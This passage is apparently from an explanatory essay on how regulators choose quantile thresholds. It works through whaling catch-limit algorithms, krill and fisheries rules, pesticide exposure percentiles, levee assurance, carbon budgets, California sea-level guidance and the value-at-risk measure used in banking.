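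For a whale population estimated at 10,000 with a coefficient of variation of 0.2, N_min is about 8,460 and the limit is 85 deaths a year at a recovery factor of 0.5. If the coefficient is 0.8, the limit falls to 55. More precise surveys therefore benefit the fleet by raising the limit, as they do under a strict P*.

These results cover only the biases Wade tested. In his model, a well-surveyed population with a recovery factor of 0.5 would settle below the target if true deaths were more than about 3.3 times the recorded number. Punt and colleagues later tested the formula against further problems, such as survival rates that vary with the environment. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Robustness of Potential Biological Removal to Monitoring, Environmental, And Management Uncertainties* reports that they found the formula robust but unable to guarantee the law's goals as conditions change. It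 suggests that managers could respond by substantially reducing the recovery factor.

### The whaling commission's 41% quantile

The International Whaling Commission decided in 1982 to pause commercial whaling, and its scientists began to design a safer way of setting catches. The Commission wanted stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of depleting a stock, and the highest sustainable yield. In 1991 its Scientific Committee chose an algorithm that a scientist named Cooke had proposed. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) explains how it works.

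The algorithm needs only the history of catches and a series of population estimates with their errors. A simple internal model moves the population forward a year at a time:

P(next year) = P − C + 1.4184 μP(1 − (P/P₀)²)

P is the number of whales, C is the catch, P₀ is the number before whaling began and μ is a measure of productivity. The algorithm starts with three unknowns and gives every value within a set range the same probability. The ranges are 0 to 0.05 for μ, 0 to 1 for the current population as a share of P₀ (D), and 0 to 1.67 for the survey bias, which is the ratio of the survey estimates to the true population. The algorithm then updates these probabilities using the surveys to produce a posterior distribution.

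The algorithm is designed to underuse the data in this step. It raises the likelihood, which measures how well each set of values fits the surveys, to the power 1/16. This is equivalent to multiplying every standard error by four, so a survey with an error of 15% counts as if its error were 60%. Catch limits therefore change slowly when a new survey arrives, and one count that is too high by chance can't raise them much.

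Each set of values implies a catch limit:

- L = 0 if D is 0.54 or less
- L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54

Suppose μ is 0.03 and there were 12,500 whales before whaling. If 80% of that number remain, the formula gives a limit of 234 whales. The limit is about 40 if 60% remain, and zero if 54% remain. Because μ, D and the survey bias are uncertain, L has a posterior distribution too. The algorithm sets the actual catch limit at a chosen quantile of that distribution, usually the 0.4102 quantile.

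The 41% is the posterior probability that the formula would have given a smaller catch if the scientists had known the unknown quantities exactly, not the chance of harm. The formula is already cautious because it stops all whaling at 54% of the original population, so taking a few more whales than L need not endanger the stock. The posterior probabilities also don't match any scientist's beliefs, because the algorithm has inflated the errors.

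Analysts tune the quantile on a simulated stock that is almost untouched and has a low maximum sustainable yield of 1% a year. They adjust the quantile until the median population after 100 years reaches a target. Whaling scientists call this target a level of "depletion", but it is the share of the original population that remains, so a higher target is more protective.

A different quantile can hit the same target if the analyst also changes the slope, which is 3 in the usual formula. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Variants of the Catch Limit Algorithm*, tuned several versions to the average population after 300 years. Two of them differed only in quantile and slope:

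| Quantile | Slope for a 72% target | Slope for a 66% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 32 |

Both versions leave the same number of whales on the tuning stock, although the 0.3 version would seem much more cautious to someone who saw only the quantile. They differ on other stocks. In a trial with a more productive stock that started at 30% of its original size, the 0.3 version tuned to 66% was so cautious that the population ended near its original size.

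The choice of quantile also matters less over time, because the posterior distribution narrows as surveys accumulate and its quantiles converge. The choice therefore affects the final population mainly through early catches. In the 300-year simulations, no sensible quantile could bring the target below 70%. A quantile above 0.5 would allow larger catches when scientists knew less.

### The dispute over how many whales to leave

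Under the original procedure, typical targets ranged from 60% to 72% of the original population. A lower target allows larger catches. Part of the argument is about how long to run the simulations and which whales to count. Early developers chose 100-year simulations somewhat arbitrarily, partly because longer ones took too much computing time. Aldrin and colleagues found that many simulated stocks kept growing after the first century. When they ran the simulations for 300 years and redefined productivity to count all whales except calves, the old targets of 60%, 66% and 72% became 72%, 74% and 78%.

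Anyone who wants larger catches can cite this as evidence that the existing rule leaves more whales than intended. In later work partly funded by Norway's fisheries ministry, the same team proposed using the 0.5 quantile with a slope of about 4.7. Given the same surveys, this would allow a catch more than one and a half times as large as the usual settings allow. None of their simulated stocks went extinct in 300 years. But in trials where a disaster killed much of the stock in a single year, a few populations came close to extinction at every tuning level. Estimates of whale productivity were also still under review.

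Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. It still calculates its limits with a Norwegian version of the algorithm, at a tuning level of 0.6, the permissive end of the traditional range. Japan's RMP Team's *A revision of the catch limits* gives a limit of 56 sei whales, or 0.4% of an estimated 15,455, and 154 Bryde's whales, or 0.9% of an estimated 16,518. The team tested both limits in simulations with different catch histories, stock boundaries and productivity, and it plans a new review after about six years.

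The figure of 56 sei whales depends on more than the tuning level. The team considered three areas for the calculation, the largest with an estimated 33,016 whales, and adopted the smallest. An independent panel had recommended using only that area in 2019, partly because few genetic samples came from the waters near Japan. A tuning level of 0.6 also means little without the period used for tuning. A rule tuned to 0.6 by the 100-year procedure leaves 72% of the stock after 300 years on the newer measure, while a rule tuned to 0.6 over 300 years leaves far fewer whales.

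### Two conditions for krill

A single quantile can miss part of what managers want to protect. A stock that never falls below a floor might still spend decades just above it, with little left for the animals that feed on it. The rule for Antarctic krill, a small crustacean that penguins, seals and whales eat, therefore has two conditions. It belongs to the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, or CCAMLR. Analysts project the krill stock forward 20 years many times, each time drawing the starting biomass, the supply of young krill and other quantities at random from plausible ranges. They then find two harvest rates:

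- the rate at which the spawning stock has a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its median unfished level during the 20 years
- the rate at which the median spawning stock after 20 years is 75% of the median unfished level

The lower of the two rates sets the catch. The first condition concerns the tail of the distribution and the second concerns the middle, so a fishery has to meet both.

The wording of the first condition matters, as it did for the 5% rule in Europe. CCAMLR's wording applies the 10% chance of depletion to the period as a whole, but dmpstats' *GYM/Grym Analysis*, a technical guide, describes it as the chance "at any given year" of the period. If that meant 10% in each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 years would be 88%.

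The main krill fishing grounds, in the Atlantic sector, have a precautionary limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year, but the fleet has to stop at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes, about 11% of that. The New Indian Express' *Antarctic krill fishing* (2026) reports that catches reached the trigger on 1 August 2025 and again on 12 August 2026. A measure that divided the trigger among four smaller areas lapsed at the end of the 2024 season, so vessels can now take the whole amount from wherever krill and their predators gather.

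Norway proposed raising the trigger to 1.2 million tonnes in 2025 but failed to get agreement, according to Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026). CCAMLR met again from 19 to 30 October 2026. *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (UA.News, 2026) reports that it again rejected a Norwegian proposal for an increase and agreed no new krill rules. The 5.61 million and 620,000 tonne figures remain in force, according to Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, a Russian report on the meeting.

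Even 1.2 million tonnes would be far below the precautionary limit. The dispute is mostly about where and when boats fish. During the breeding season penguins can't travel far from their colonies, so a rule about total krill biomass can't protect them from heavy fishing nearby. The countries also negotiated the two conditions when baleen whales were scarce in these waters. As whales recover they will need more krill, and 75% may no longer be enough.

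### Do P* rules deliver the risk they state?

P* rules are derived from a formula, so simulations can check whether they produce the chance of overfishing that managers chose. Wilberg and colleagues tested eight catch rules on simulated stocks resembling fast-growing butterfish, summer flounder and slow-growing spiny dogfish. Each stock had 30 years of light, moderate or heavy fishing, then 35 to 45 years under the rule, with a new assessment every two years. The researchers ran 1,000 histories per scenario and calculated the share of years with overfishing.

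Three of the rules used a fixed P* of 40% and differed only in the coefficient of variation that they assumed for the overfishing limit:

| Assumed coefficient of variation | Catch as a share of the estimated limit | Years with overfishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 91% | in some scenarios, over half the years in more than a quarter of histories, even with good data |
| 0.7 | 85% | 30% or less in many scenarios, but sometimes over half with poor data |
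| 1.0 | 81% | 30% or less in many scenarios |

So the same nominal 40% produced different results. Overfishing was usually less frequent than P* implied with the wider spreads, presumably because the simulated assessments were more accurate than the rule assumed, but it could be more frequent with the narrowest. Each simulated assessment's errors also persisted, with a correlation between successive years that was typically between 0.6 and 0.9. This persistence widened the range of results, and overfishing tended to occur in consecutive years.

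Rules that lowered P* for smaller stocks did better. For heavily fished stocks, they limited overfishing to fewer than 40% of years, and in some cases fewer than 20%. When data were poor, only these rules consistently kept the middle half of results below the legal ceiling of 50%.

The stricter rules lowered catches in the first years, but by the end catches were similar to those under looser rules, and slightly higher for the medium and slow-growing stocks. The most cautious rules also left 20% to 40% more fish than a rule with no margin. This strengthens the case that a P* of 0.45 is too high for a healthy stock. Wilberg and colleagues warn that the result depends on yield changing little around the best fishing rate, which may not hold for every species.

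A longer wait between collecting data and setting the catch limit, or between assessments, reduced both catches and stocks and made overfishing more common. The researchers also tried phasing in changes by averaging the new catch limit with the old one. This pushed overfishing above 50% when assessments were five years apart and the supply of young fish was highly variable. A council should therefore test its own version before using the federal option to phase in changes.

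In her thesis, *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* (2012), Emily Susko simulated three species at three levels of uncertainty, with less reassuring results. For the kind of species whose supply of young fish varies greatly from year to year, the chance of overfishing was higher than P* and grew over time. Lower values of P* also made the risk less predictable, because they depend on the tail of the estimated distribution, which scientists know least well.

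Mildenberger, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management*, compared rules for overfished stocks with different life histories. They simulated stocks with fish of different ages but assessed them with a simpler model of total biomass. In their preprint, the most effective rule combined a P* margin with a biomass threshold below which fishing is reduced. In the published version, they conclude only that some combinations of thresholds and margins offer a better trade-off between risk and yield than others, and that the trade-off depends heavily on the species and on how uncertain the science is. Both versions fit the Mid-Atlantic result that a margin for uncertainty works better when the rule also responds to a shrinking stock.

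### Choices inside the test

A simulation can only reveal problems that its designers thought to include. Wilberg and colleagues assumed that fleets never exceeded their limits, because they wanted to test the rules alone. They also counted overfishing only when the fishing rate exceeded a standard proxy for the best rate. For the dogfish-like stock, the proxy was higher than the true best rate, so they missed some years of harmful fishing. When they corrected this, the rules still ranked the same at avoiding overfishing, but strict rules no longer had an advantage in long-term catch.

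Analysts also have to decide which failures are plausible enough to matter. If a rule must pass every trial, a single extreme scenario can set the quantile for all stocks, as imprecise seal surveys did for whales. If analysts average over trials instead, they need a probability for each, so they still have to judge unknown probabilities, which simulation seemed to avoid.

The objective still contains a judgment about how much harm to tolerate. The marine mammal law supplied the target range, but Wade, a scientist, proposed the 95% probability and the periods of 20 and 100 years. Those numbers determine how much risk a seal population bears, yet a fisherman or conservationist who reads the formula sees only a 20th percentile. The Whaling Commission handled this better in one respect, because its members set the level of 54% below which whaling stops. Agencies that tune a quantile can make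 the choice visible by publishing the objective, the period and the list of simulated conditions alongside it, and by asking managers to approve the objective before the analysts start.

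## Percentiles in chemical, flood and climate rules

Whaling scientists tuned their quantile by simulating a century or more of catches. Regulators of pesticides, floods and sea-level rise have mostly picked percentiles by argument and then defended them against critics. Their figures run from 50% to 99.9%, but a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a stricter rule, because each is a percentage of something different:

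| Rule | Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides in US food | 99.9% | Daily doses, across people and days |
| Benchmark dose for a toxic chemical | 95% | Repeated experiments |
| Ammonia in New Zealand rivers and lakes | 80% to 99% | Species |
| US levees | 99%, then 90% or 95% | Years, then uncertainty about flood height |
| Carbon budgets | 50% or 67% | Uncertainty about how strongly CO₂ warms the planet |
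| California sea-level guidance, 2018 | 99.5% | Uncertainty about sea-level rise on a given emissions path |

### One day in a thousand

US law lets the EPA allow a pesticide residue in food only if there is a "reasonable certainty" that it will do no harm. The EPA's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure* (2000) explains how the agency applies this standard to the residue a person swallows in one day. A computer model takes one person's diet for one day from a national survey, draws a residue level at random for each food, and adds up the dose. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of daily doses, and the EPA compares its 99.9th percentile with a safe dose. The EPA usually gets the safe dose by dividing a dose from animal results by a standard safety factor of 100, and it may divide again, normally by ten, to protect children.

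The percentile covers both people and days, so there are two ways to describe the remaining 0.1%. If a pesticide barely passed, about 270,000 of the 270 million Americans at the time would exceed the safe dose on any given day. EPA prefers to say that a typical person would exceed it once every two to three years, which is true only if those days are spread evenly across people. Someone who eats large amounts of one heavily treated fruit could exceed the safe dose far more often, and EPA concedes that the frequency depends on a person's diet.

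Some critics thought this left too many people exposed, including children. EPA answered that its data tended to overstate doses and that most people above the limit would be only slightly above it. The second claim depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. If doses are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, half of the doses above the 99.9th percentile are less than 1.22 times that percentile, and a tenth are more than 1.9 times it. With a log standard deviation of 2, these figures are 1.5 and 3.5. These excesses are small compared with a hundredfold margin, if the margin is as large as EPA believes. EPA's outside scientific advisers on pesticides noted that a full estimate of risk would also need to include differences in people's sensitivity to the chemical.

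Farm, food and chemical trade groups, on the other side, argued that a few extreme survey answers and cautious assumptions about residues had inflated the 99.9th percentile. *Overestimation Bias and Other Pitfalls Associated with the Estimated 99.9th Percentile* (Chaisson, Sielken and Waylett, 1999) made a similar case in a toxicology journal. The US Department of Agriculture, which ran the food survey, worried that the survey had too few records to support such a high percentile.

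The worry was strongest for infants. The 1989–91 survey had complete records for only 202 infants, covering 606 days of eating, so on average fewer than one day would lie beyond the 99.9th percentile. A later survey raised the total to 2,972 days, which would put about three beyond it. EPA replied that it needed the tail of the dose, and that an ordinary serving with an unusually high residue can also produce a high dose. It also found that the 99.9th percentile typically varied by less than 1% to 3% with about 1,000 runs of the model. This shows only that the simulation is stable, since more runs don't make up for the small number of infants surveyed.

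EPA kept the 99.9th percentile but made it a starting point. Its scientists now identify which foods and residues produce the highest doses, and officials may use a different percentile if doubtful data account for the result, though EPA expected this to be rare. EPA argued that a lower percentile would need a public health justification, because at the 99th percentile a typical person would exceed the safe dose once every few months. Canada adopted the policy in the Pest Management Regulatory Agency's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold of Concern* (2003), as part of an effort to align North American pesticide rules.

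### How cautious assumptions compound

EPA had previously used the 95th percentile, so some people thought that it had raised the standard. In most cases, the old method was in fact much stricter. It assumed that farmers had treated the whole of every crop on which they were allowed to use the pesticide, and that every item carried the highest legal residue. For one widely used pesticide, EPA gives these doses as a share of the reference dose, which is the safe dose before any extra factor for children:

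| Group | Old method, 95th percentile | New method, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 770% | 50% |
| Infants | 1,500% | 38% |
| Children aged 1 to 6 | 1,610% | 67% |

(The doses listed beside these percentages imply 28% for infants under the new method.) The pesticide failed badly at the 95th percentile but passed comfortably at the 99.9th because the new method used realistic residues.

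The old method's error is common wherever an assessor multiplies several cautious values. Suppose a dose is the product of three independent factors, such as the concentration of a chemical, the amount a person eats and the number of years they eat it. Each factor is lognormal, with a log standard deviation of σ. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above its median on the log scale, so setting all three to their 95th percentiles puts the product 4.93σ above its median. But the product's log standard deviation is only √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another. The estimate is therefore 4.93 / 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is the 99.8th percentile.

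With n such factors, the estimate is 1.645 × √n standard deviations above the median:

| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95th |
| 2 | 99.0th |
| 3 | 99.8th |
| 5 | 99.99th |

An assessor who wants the 95th percentile of a product of three factors should set each factor at only about its 83rd percentile. The compounding is weaker if the factors tend to be high together, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. It is also weaker if the assessor is cautious about only some of the factors. With one factor at its 95th percentile and the other two at their medians, the product is at its 83rd percentile.

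Two studies measured this effect in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. In 1993 Burmaster and Harris found that the programme's standard calculation, which combines several high inputs, gave an estimate well above the 95th percentile of the risks in a full simulation. In 1997 Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins recalculated the risks at many sites using average inputs instead of cautious ones, and the estimates fell substantially. This supported Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint that such caution can lead to spending on the wrong hazards.

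Adam Finkel, later director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, had already disputed the general charge of excessive caution in a 1989 article, *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* He argued that critics counted the cautious steps in an assessment and overlooked those that make risk look smaller. Assessors often leave out unusually susceptible people, exposure to several chemicals at once, and untested chemicals.

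An omission of this kind can undo much of the compounding. Suppose an assessor sets three factors at their 95th percentiles but ignores susceptibility, which varies twice as much (on the log scale) as any of the three. This in effect treats everyone as having median susceptibility, so the estimate falls at the 97th percentile of the true distribution instead of the 99.8th. The Superfund studies could not have detected such an omission, because they changed only the inputs to the assessors' models. Their results show that the inputs were cautious, but not that the final estimates were too high.

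A high percentile can also be close to the mean when a distribution is very skewed. For a lognormal risk with a log standard deviation of 2, the 95th percentile is 3.6 times the mean. With a log standard deviation of 3, it is only 1.5 times the mean, so an official who replaced it with the mean would lower the estimate by about a third. None of this proves that omissions and caution cancel out at a particular site. That depends on the chemical and the people exposed, so a general verdict that risk assessments are too cautious, or not cautious enough, is of little use to an official responsible for one site.

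EPA's pesticide method partly solves this problem. The analyst carries whole distributions through the calculation and officials apply one percentile at the end, so anyone can see how cautious the exposure estimate is meant to be. But EPA still multiplies fixed factors of ten to calculate the safe dose, so nobody can say what percentile of actual harm the combined rule corresponds to.

### A lower bound on a toxic dose

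The safe dose is based on the highest dose at which an experiment found no harm. A small experiment is more likely to miss harm, so a company that tests fewer animals can end up with a higher "safe" dose. If none of 10 animals at a given dose falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 50 animals, the upper bound is 6%.

Many regulators now prefer a benchmark dose. The analyst fits a curve to the results at all the tested doses and reads off the dose that causes a chosen amount of harm, often illness in an extra 10% of animals. The analyst then takes the lower 95% confidence bound on that dose. Suppose the best estimate is 10 milligrams and its logarithm has a standard error of 0.2. The bound is 10 × exp(−1.645 × 0.2), or 7.2 milligrams. With a quarter as many animals, the standard error would be about 0.4 and the bound 5.2 milligrams, so under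 this method the smaller study gives the lower starting dose.

The 10% is a share of the animals, and the 95% is the share of repeated experiments in which the bound would fall below the true benchmark dose. Neither percentage describes people, so regulators still divide the bound by safety factors to allow for differences between animals and humans and among humans. Chiu and Slob would replace these factors with distributions. The bound also relies on the analyst having fitted the right kind of curve. Two curves that match the data equally well can give different doses, especially if the chosen amount of harm is too small for the experiment to detect.

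### Which species are left unprotected

Rules that protect wildlife from water pollution often apply a percentile across species. Scientists collect the highest harmless concentration for each species they have tested and fit a distribution to the results. The concentration that "protects 95% of species" is the 5th percentile of this distribution. Hickey (2014), in *Derivation of indicative ammoniacal nitrogen guidelines for the National Objectives Framework*, calculated these values for ammonia in New Zealand's fresh water, using 19 species:

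| Share of species protected | Ammonia limit, mg of nitrogen per litre |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 1.2 |

The government had proposed the 80% value as a national "bottom line" that every river and lake would have to meet. Hickey objected on the basis of which species it would leave out. The 1.2 milligram limit was higher than the harmless concentration for every mussel in the dataset and for a native fingernail clam, although mayflies and fish tolerated more. He recommended the 90% value, which matched the clam's threshold of 0.54. Two of the North American mussels would still be affected, but they don't live in New Zealand. (His summary table still describes this band as 80% protection.)

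The 20% of species that the limit would have exposed were a group of related animals rather than a random sample of wildlife. If these animals do something that the others cannot, such as filtering the water, losing them could harm the species that the limit nominally protects. A regulator therefore needs to see the list of unprotected species as well as the percentage.

The strictest limit depends heavily on the fitted curve. The most sensitive of the 19 species had a harmless concentration of 0.24 milligrams, and the 99% value of 0.03 is an eighth of that. With so few species, the scientists can estimate the 1st percentile only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape below the lowest measurement.

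EPA's *Reference Condition*, which advises US states on limits for nitrogen and phosphorus, takes a percentile across bodies of water instead. A state measures nutrient concentrations in reference waters, which people have barely disturbed, and sets the limit at a chosen percentile. The 75th percentile leaves a margin in case some of the reference waters are polluted, but about a quarter of them would exceed the limit. EPA considers the 90th more defensible if the state is confident that its reference waters are healthy. It suggests a lower percentile if the region has no undisturbed waters or the data are few and mixed. The choice of percentile therefore reflects both natural differences between waters and the state's doubts about its data.

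### Two percentiles for one levee

US levee evaluation used separate percentiles for variability and uncertainty. To account for variation between years, flood-insurance rules use the flood with a 1% chance in any year, which is the 99th percentile of yearly floods. But engineers estimate the height of this flood from a short record of river levels, so a levee built exactly to the estimate might be too low. The US Army Corps of Engineers therefore added a second percentile to account for this uncertainty. Its *USACE Process for the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Levee System Evaluation* (2010) required 90% assurance that a levee would contain the 1% flood, or 95% if the levee had less than the customary three feet of spare height.

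Suppose the best estimate of the 1% flood is 10 feet above the riverbank, with a standard error of 1 foot and errors that follow a bell curve. A levee with 90% assurance has to be 10 + 1.28 = 11.3 feet high. Suppose also that each year's highest flood follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 feet, and that the uncertainty is entirely about its mean. Averaging over that uncertainty gives the overall chance that water tops the levee in a given year:

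| Levee height | Assurance of containing the 1% flood | Overall yearly chance of overtopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 feet | 50% | 1.9% |
| 10.5 feet | 71% | 1.0% |
| 11.3 feet | 90% | 0.4% |
| 11.6 feet | 95% | 0.24% |
| 13.0 feet | 99.9% | 0.03% |

On average, floods would overtop a levee built to the best estimate almost twice as often as intended, because building the levee too low raises the chance of a flood by more than building it too high by the same amount reduces it.

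The fixed three-foot margin, like other safety factors, gives less assurance when uncertainty is greater. It gives 99.9% assurance on this river, but would give 93% if the standard error were 2 feet and only 84% if it were 3 feet. A rule that fixes the assurance instead of the margin requires higher levees where engineers know less about the river.

The Corps began moving towards this approach in the 1990s, and flood-insurance officials objected to an early version. In a letter reprinted in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000), they proposed a simpler test. A levee would qualify if it was structurally sound and everywhere higher than the water level that the Corps' simulation gave a 1% chance of being reached each year. If that simulation averaged over the uncertainty, a levee that just met this test would be 10.5 feet high in the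 example, 0.8 feet lower than one with 90% assurance.

The officials had a good argument, because the overall chance of overtopping determines how often people should expect to be flooded. Levees with the same assurance can give communities different levels of protection. With a standard error of 2 feet, a levee with 90% assurance would have an overall yearly overtopping chance of about 0.54%, compared with 0.4% on the better-known river. The case for assurance is that an insurance map sorts land into two classes, and a town behind an approved levee may stop buying flood insurance. Officials therefore have a reason to limit the share of levees they approve by mistake. The Corps' rule limits that share to a tenth, if its uncertainty estimates are right.

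The circular expired in August 2012, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2019), but it remained the basis for evaluations for several more years. The 2019 bulletin told staff to stop using it for new evaluations and to recommend levees for approval based on a risk assessment. A levee's safety depends on more than its height, because water can seep through it or wash it away before reaching the top. A percentile for flood height does not account for the chance of such a failure.

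### Carbon budgets at even odds

A levee faces a new flood every year, but there is only one climate. The percentages attached to carbon budgets therefore describe uncertainty alone. A remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of holding warming below a limit. Forster et al. (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, give these budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes:

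| Warming limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C lasts about three years, and the budget for an 83% chance lasts less than nine months.

The calculation applies a quantile threshold in reverse, working back from a warming limit to the emissions it allows. For 1.5 °C, the scientists start with the 0.26 °C left after the 1.24 °C of human-caused warming in 2016–2025, and subtract 0.10 °C for the future effect of other pollutants. They divide the remaining 0.16 °C by the median estimate of the warming caused by each trillion tonnes of CO₂, which is 0.45 °C. This gives about 355 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. Subtracting about 220 billion for emissions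 since then and for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost leaves about 135 billion, close to the published 130. For a 67% chance, they use a higher percentile of the warming per tonne. The published budget of 80 billion implies a value of about 0.53 °C per trillion tonnes.

Most of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C is already used, so a small change in the percentile has a large effect on what remains. Raising the chance of staying within the limit from 50% to 67% cuts the remaining budget by 38% for 1.5 °C but by only 18% for 2 °C.

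The scientists publish carbon budgets for seven probabilities and let governments choose among them. The two-thirds figure comes from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. Summaries often leave out the other probabilities. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers based on the same work, gives only the 50% budget for 1.5 °C. That budget leaves an even chance of exceeding 1.5 °C, which is also the highest chance of overfishing that US courts allow. But a fishery council can correct a bad year with a smaller quota, while CO₂ stays in the air for centuries and is expensive to remove.

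Revising the estimates can change a carbon budget more than changing the percentile does. The budgets are about 370 billion tonnes smaller than those in the last IPCC assessment, which counted from 2020. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of this. The other 120 billion come from new estimates, mainly of how much warming will appear as air pollution that reflects sunlight declines. Those 120 billion tonnes are more than twice the difference between the 50% and 67% budgets for 1.5 °C. Revisions can also increase a budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* reports that the 50% budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes after another year of emissions, because human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Scientists also disagree about today's figure. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts it at 170 billion tonnes for the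 same limit and odds.

The stated chances cover uncertainty about the immediate warming from each tonne of CO₂, but not about the warming that may continue after emissions stop or the response to other pollutants. How much those pollutants are cut could raise or lower the budgets by around 200 billion tonnes. When the scientists include more of these uncertainties, some budgets for low warming limits and high chances of success fall below zero. A government that adopts the 67% budget should therefore not assume it has a 67% chance of meeting the limit.

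### California stops choosing by probability

California's guidance on sea-level rise adopted a rule based on probabilities in 2018 and has since moved partly away from it. The 2010 version and its 2013 update gave ranges without probabilities. Under the 2018 edition, for a project that could tolerate flooding, such as a coastal path, planners could use the top of the likely range, which the sea had about a 17% chance of exceeding. For homes and other buildings that would be costly to lose or move, they used a level with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded. For critical infrastructure, the guidance added an extreme scenario called H++, whose probability scientists could not estimate. For San Francisco in 2100, under high emissions, the three levels were 3.4, 6.9 and 10.2 feet.

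The 0.5% chance applied only if the world followed the stated emissions path. If high emissions had a 30% chance, and the sea could not rise that far on any lower path, the overall chance would be 0.15%. The 2018 guidance gave no probabilities for the emissions paths, so planners could not calculate the overall risk without guessing them. The 0.5% level was also in the far tail of the projections, which depends on how quickly the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. Scientists knew little about this, and the next estimate could easily change the estimated rise at that level by a foot or more.

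The H++ scenario, which had no assigned probability but determined what planners should prepare for at the most sensitive sites, caused the most trouble. Counties complained that it made planning difficult, according to CSAC's *Public Comment Period Open for Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024), a bulletin from their state association. The California Ocean Science Trust (2023) explained that a new IPCC assessment had made such extreme projections less plausible, and H++ lost credibility within about five years.

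The California Ocean Protection Council (2024) adopted a new edition of its sea-level rise guidance in June 2024. Planners now choose among scenarios, which the California Coastal Commission (2024) describes as hypothetical futures spanning the plausible range. Scientists can still use the projections to say how likely each scenario is on a given emissions path, but planners no longer use a stated probability to choose the height. Grenier and Sencan, in *Sea Level Rise in California*, report that the draft recommended preparing for 3.1 to 6.6 feet by 2100 if high emissions continue. The top of that range is 3.6 feet below the old extreme figure for San Francisco. Surfrider, a campaign group, notes that the guidance keeps the high scenario for long-lived projects that cannot tolerate flooding.

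Scenarios avoid the false precision of a 0.5% tail, and engineers can design for a few standard heights without revising them after every new projection. But planners who choose the high scenario no longer state how much risk they accept. Two towns could choose it for the same kind of building while holding very different views about emissions, and their plans would not show the difference. The guidance is not a regulatory document, so agencies that issue building permits can still ask developers for the chance of exceeding the chosen height on each emissions path, then decide openly which paths to take seriously.

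## What a quantile leaves out

A quantile threshold restricts how often harm may exceed the limit, but not by how much. Bank regulators relied on a quantile of loss for about twenty years, then largely replaced it because it left out the worst losses. Engineers who assess safety software have found a related problem, which is that someone can be very confident that a failure is unlikely and still face a large average chance of failure.

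### Two harms with the same 95th percentile

Suppose two harms both have a 95th percentile of 100. The first follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of harm reduces the chance of going higher by the same proportion. The second follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance falls by the same proportion each time the harm doubles:

P(H > h) = (m/h)^α

Here m is the smallest possible harm, and the exponent α determines how quickly the tail thins. If α is 1.2, doubling the level of harm divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2.3.

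| | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23 | 15 |
| Mean | 33 | 49 |
| 95th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| 99th percentile | 154 | 382 |
| 99.9th percentile | 231 | 2,605 |
| Average harm beyond the 95th percentile | 133 | 600 |

An exponential harm that passes 100 exceeds it by 33 on average, which is also its overall mean. For a Pareto harm, the average beyond any level is α/(α − 1) times that level, or six times here. The worst 5% of cases contribute 20% of the expected harm in the exponential case and 61% in the Pareto case. Yet the Pareto harm has the lower median, so someone who had seen only a few ordinary years might think it safer.

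Knowing the 95th percentile exactly is not enough to determine the average harm beyond it, which also depends on the exponent of the power-law tail. If that percentile is 100 and the exponent is 1.5, the average harm beyond it is 300. With an exponent of 1.1 the average is 1,100, and with an exponent of 1 or less it is infinite.

### Value at risk

Banks call a quantile of loss *value at risk*. If a portfolio has a ten-day 99% value at risk of $10 million, its owner has a 1% chance of losing more than that over the ten days. From 1996, the international standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision let banks use value at risk to calculate how much capital to hold against falls in market prices. The committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) defines the measure as the "worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. That wording is easy to misread, because at 99% a bank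 should expect a worse loss in one period out of a hundred.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of risk ρ should have. Three are simple. A portfolio that always loses at least as much as another should have at least as high a risk, doubling every position should double the risk, and adding a certain loss of k should raise the risk by k. The fourth is subadditivity:

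ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

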